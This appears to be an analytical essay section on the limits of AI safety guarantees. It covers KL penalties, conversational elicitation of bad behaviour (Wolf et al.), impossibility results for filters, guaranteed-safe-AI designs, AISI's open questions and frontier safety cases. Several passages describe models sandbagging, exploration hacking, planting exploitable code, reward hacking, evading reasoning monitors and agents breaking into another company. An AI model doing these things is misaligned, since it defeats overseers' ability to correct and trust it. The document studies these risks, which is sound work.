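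A positive probability can still be negligible. At β = 0.2, each further point of penalty divides the odds of the bad reply by about 148, so a reward of −3.2 would reduce its probability to about one in a billion. This assumes that the reward model detects the bad reply every time. If it misses one bad reply in 1,000 and gives it a reward of 0, the missed replies keep a total probability of about 0.00001 however large the penalty is. That is about 10,000 times one in a billion, so the reward model's mistakes matter far more than the fact that a penalty cannot reduce the probability to zero.

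Decoding rules, which determine how the system picks tokens from the model's probabilities, can reduce the probability of some replies to exactly zero. Nucleus sampling, for example, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.95, and discards the rest. If a harmful reply can begin only with a token of probability 0.01, and more probable tokens already add up to 0.95, the system can't give that reply. After a different message, though, the same token might have probability 0.3 and be kept. A developer can ban a token in every conversation, much as NJFun's designers left out actions, but the model may then say the same thing in other words.

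### How a conversation can make rare behaviour common

A tiny probability would matter little if it stayed tiny in every conversation. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, show conditions under which it doesn't. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, scores every sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. It treats the model as a mixture of an ill-behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

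P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before the conversation starts. The idea is that a model learns from many kinds of text, some polite and some abusive, and treats the conversation so far as evidence about which kind it is continuing. By Bayes' theorem,

odds of the ill-behaved part after a text = α/(1 − α) × P₋(text)/P₊(text)

Suppose α is one in a million, and the conversation so far is a million times as probable under P₋ as under P₊. The two parts then have equal weight. If their average scores are −0.8 and +0.9, the model's expected score falls from about 0.9 to 0.05.

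Wolf and colleagues prove that if α is above zero, some prompt brings the model's average behaviour as close as one likes to that of the ill-behaved part. The proof assumes that the ill-behaved part stays bad after any text, and that the two parts stay different enough for more text to keep shifting the odds between them. The prompt length that suffices grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Making the ill-behaved part a thousand times rarer adds 6.9/β sentences to that length, where β is not the KL penalty but a measure of how strongly an average sentence shifts the odds. Their estimates of β run from 5 to 20, so the addition is at most 1.4 sentences.

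Common safeguards lengthen the text a user must supply but do not remove the problem. Choosing the best of eight replies, as Sparrow did, adds 2.1/β sentences. Standing instructions to behave well add an amount that grows with their length. In a conversation, the model's own good replies count as evidence for the well-behaved part, so the user must supply more text than in a single prompt. Wolf and colleagues note that nucleus sampling doesn't help, because the model's whole distribution moves towards the ill-behaved part.

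It is less clear whether real models meet the conditions. Any distribution can be split into two parts, but the theorem needs an ill-behaved part that stays bad and stays distinct, and a nonzero chance of a bad reply doesn't guarantee that. For example, a chatbot could ignore the user and draw every reply at random from a fixed list in which one reply in 10,000 is an insult. It would eventually insult someone, but no message would make an insult more likely. So the result about KL penalties does not by itself imply that users can bring back whatever training has made rare.

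Wolf and colleagues tested their theory on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They had no way to extract an ill-behaved part from the model, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used that instead. With suitable text in its context, the original model came to behave like the copy within a few sentences, roughly as predicted. This is good evidence that context can undo some of this model's training, but weaker evidence that the model is a mixture of well-behaved and ill-behaved parts. In one experiment, they treated the chat model as the well-behaved part, and its measured distance from the copy stayed large. In another, they treated it as the whole mixture, and the distance fell towards zero. Details of the set-up may explain the difference, but under the theory the same model can't be both. Wolf and colleagues leave it to later research to establish how far real models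 decompose this way.

Wolf and colleagues also offer an open conjecture that reinforcement learning may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring back, since their estimate of β was five times higher for the chat model than for the version without such training. For example, if training raised log(1/α) from 5 to 20 and β from 1 to 5, the ill-behaved part would become about 3 million times rarer, but the main term in the sufficient length, log(1/α)/β, would fall from five sentences to four.

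Even when its conditions hold, the theorem applies only to users who supply enough of the right text, so it doesn't contradict a bound like C3LLM's, which holds for a stated distribution of conversations. Wolf and colleagues add that limiting prompt length could in theory protect a well-trained model, and they recommend controlling the model during use as well as in training.

### Requests that a filter has no time to understand

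One way to control a model during use is to filter its inputs and outputs. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this cannot work for some models. The main result concerns a prompt filter that runs much faster than the model, cannot see the model's internals during use, and must let through nearly all innocent prompts. The result also assumes that innocent prompts are varied.

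The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle takes little time to create but a long time to solve, even with many computers, because each step depends on the result of the one before. The original example, from 1996, relies on repeatedly squaring a number modulo the product of two large primes. Under this assumption, for some model, there is a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from innocent ones, because only the model has enough time to uncover what the prompts conceal.

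Ball and colleagues give two variants in which the filter may run for any polynomial time, a standard definition of feasible computation. These variants assume only that one-way functions or public-key encryption exist, as most of modern cryptography already does. The tradeoff is that the model must cooperate with the attacker.

They also consider filters that read the model's replies. Again assuming time-lock puzzles exist, they can construct, for any model, a second model and a definition of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful replies from the original's. This holds even if the filter has more time than the model. Their example of a harm that is hard to judge is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client.

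These results leave a good deal possible:

- A filter can still catch harms that are easy to judge. As Ball and colleagues acknowledge, filtering replies is then trivial. A ban on listed words and a block on unconfirmed payments both belong here.
- A system can accept only a few inputs. The theorem about prompts needs a varied supply of innocent ones, and NJFun's yes-or-no grammar had none.
- Developers can examine the model's internals, although the theorems don't show that this would be enough.
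- A filter can use as much computing time as the model. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then keep the untrusted model instead of using the filter's, and who would vouch for the filter. But a filter that can only answer yes or no has fewer ways to do harm than a model that writes to users, so the extra cost could be worth paying.

The researchers concede that the models in their proofs are contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have later led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from an Ethereum contract in 2016. That is a good reason to take the possibility seriously. However, their conclusion that filters outside the model cannot achieve safety goes beyond the theorems, which rule out only a filter that works for every model. A particular filter on a particular chatbot may still stop most of the attacks people try, and a developer can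 measure how many it stops.

### World model, specification and verifier

None of these results rules out a proof about a system that its developers designed for the purpose. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to build such systems from three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world, including what its designers are unsure about.
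- The specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof or a bound, which others can check, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The booking rule for NJFun is a small example. The world model consists of the software's code and the answers the recogniser can return. The specification requires a recorded "yes" before each booking, and a person can verify the rule with a short argument. If the world model also included misheard answers, the verifier could provide only a bound on unwanted bookings.

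Dalrymple and colleagues accept bounds of this kind as well as proofs for all inputs, so tiny nonzero probabilities do not rule out a guarantee. Their guarantee also covers the whole system, including the software around the neural network. They want society to decide through collective deliberation how much risk the specification allows, for example by setting how many accidents of a given severity may happen each year.

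They argue that tests alone can't support such a guarantee. OpenAI's staff and outside testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Conditions can also change after a test, as when drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars. One of their examples overstates what a test can prove. They suggest that if a car drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of passing the test. With 95% confidence, we can conclude only that the rate is below about three failures per million miles.

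They use bridges to illustrate the value of theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better understanding of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% a decade.

### No adequate model of the listener

A chatbot's effects depend on how people respond to what they read, and nobody has a theory of that comparable to the physics of iron and steel that bridge engineers could rely on. If the specification is "no reply leads a user to harm themselves", the world model would have to include the probability that each kind of user acts on each possible reply. Simulated users are the nearest thing available to such a model, and Phan and colleagues found them a poor guide to real customers.

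Dalrymple and colleagues advise that a world model should include more outcomes than are likely to occur. A fully cautious model of conversation would allow that any sentence might lead somebody to harm themselves, so no chatbot could pass verification. Assigning probabilities to several world models doesn't solve the problem either. If a developer is 90% sure of a model in which the risk is one in a million, and has no idea what happens otherwise, the upper bound on the overall risk is just over 10%.

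A developer can avoid modelling the listener by writing the specification about text or actions. For example, "The chatbot never states a dose above the maximum in the database" requires only a reliable way to recognise doses. But this guarantee would not cover a user who takes a permitted dose twice or with another drug. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to define formally, and suggest using definitions for particular settings or combining several specifications. For dialogue, their approach currently looks most practical where software carries out the step that could cause harm, such as making a payment or booking.

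### The AI Security Institute's open questions

*Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* is a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It invites researchers to prove when AI agents "can't game, sandbag or exploit rewards", but most of the questions in its seven problem areas call for experiments. Several concern scalable oversight, which means rewarding AI systems correctly on tasks too hard for people to judge efficiently. Scalable oversight methods work only if small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output, and AISI admits that researchers may be unable to prove this.

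One problem is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately withholds its best answers so that training won't change its behaviour. A policy-gradient method can learn only from replies the model gives, so if the model avoids certain replies, training might never reach a policy with the highest possible reward, even if every such policy were safe. AISI asks how often this happens in practice, and whether a KL penalty or other adjustments could prevent it.

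Another problem arises when many answers deserve the same reward. Suppose ten pieces of code all work, but two contain a weakness that an attacker could use later. A misaligned model could keep choosing those two without losing any reward. AISI wants training methods that prevent this, and lists KL-penalised reinforcement learning among the candidates to test. It might help because, under the formula for the best policy, replies with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model. If the two weak versions made up 20% of working answers before training, they still do afterwards. This helps only if training reaches the best policy and the reference model did not already favour the weak versions.

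AISI also asks what happens when developers repeatedly fix the reward hacks they notice. Suppose a model has learned 80 obvious hacks and 20 subtle ones, and the developers remove 95% of the obvious ones but only 10% of the subtle ones. Of the 22 that remain, 18 are subtle. The model cheats in far fewer ways, but most of them are hard to detect, so a drop in discovered hacks would be poor evidence that few are left.

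### Safety cases

Developers who can't prove that a system is safe can still set out their reasons for believing it is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. AISI extends the definition to training.

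A safety case can combine different kinds of evidence. To argue that fewer than one conversation in 1,000 contains a request for a password, a developer might cite 3,700 test conversations with no such request, a measured error rate for the judge model, and a comparison of the test conversations with real ones. If each of the three is sound with 95% confidence, the union bound guarantees only 85% confidence in the whole argument. In practice, the developer may have no confidence level for the comparison with real conversations.

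OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). The proposal followed several security incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

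According to the technical guidelines summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should check that training data and graders don't reward hacks, and should penalise models that exploit the test environment. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitors that read its reasoning. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each safety case and any of them should be able to veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

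A programmer could prove that the pause follows an unanswered alert, as with the timed notices for companion chatbots. But they would have to measure how often the monitor raises the alert when something goes wrong. A second monitor helps more if it fails independently of the first. In that case, if each misses 1% of incidents, together they miss one in 10,000. If the second instead misses half of the incidents the first misses, together they miss one in 200.

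The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of the finished model, so a developer could follow all of them and still release a chatbot that flatters its users. Ruling that out would take a separate argument, with evidence from conversations.

*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a LessWrong post, warns that people assigned to argue that a system is safe may reason towards the conclusion they want. It also quotes Joshua Clymer, who thinks safety cases help researchers think clearly, on failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. For example, a failure that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 has less than a 4% chance of appearing in 3,700 test conversations. If 800 million people each had one conversation a week, it would happen about 8,000 times a week. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi says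 OpenAI's list is well worth carrying out but doubts that it would be an adequate safety case for sufficiently advanced systems.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases and its stricter requirements were slowing releases. OpenAI also considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. Like NJFun's list of actions, this restriction doesn't depend on what the model has learned, but it works only if the barrier holds, so OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break through it.

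OpenAI has also engaged four outside organisations to complement its safety cases. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will test four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to work covertly against its developers:

- Training did not encourage it.
- Demanding tests do not elicit it.
- It has not occurred during internal use.
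- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish its conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues it falls short of an earlier promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a further proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set capability limit. OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity and other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open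 how anyone would enforce the limits.
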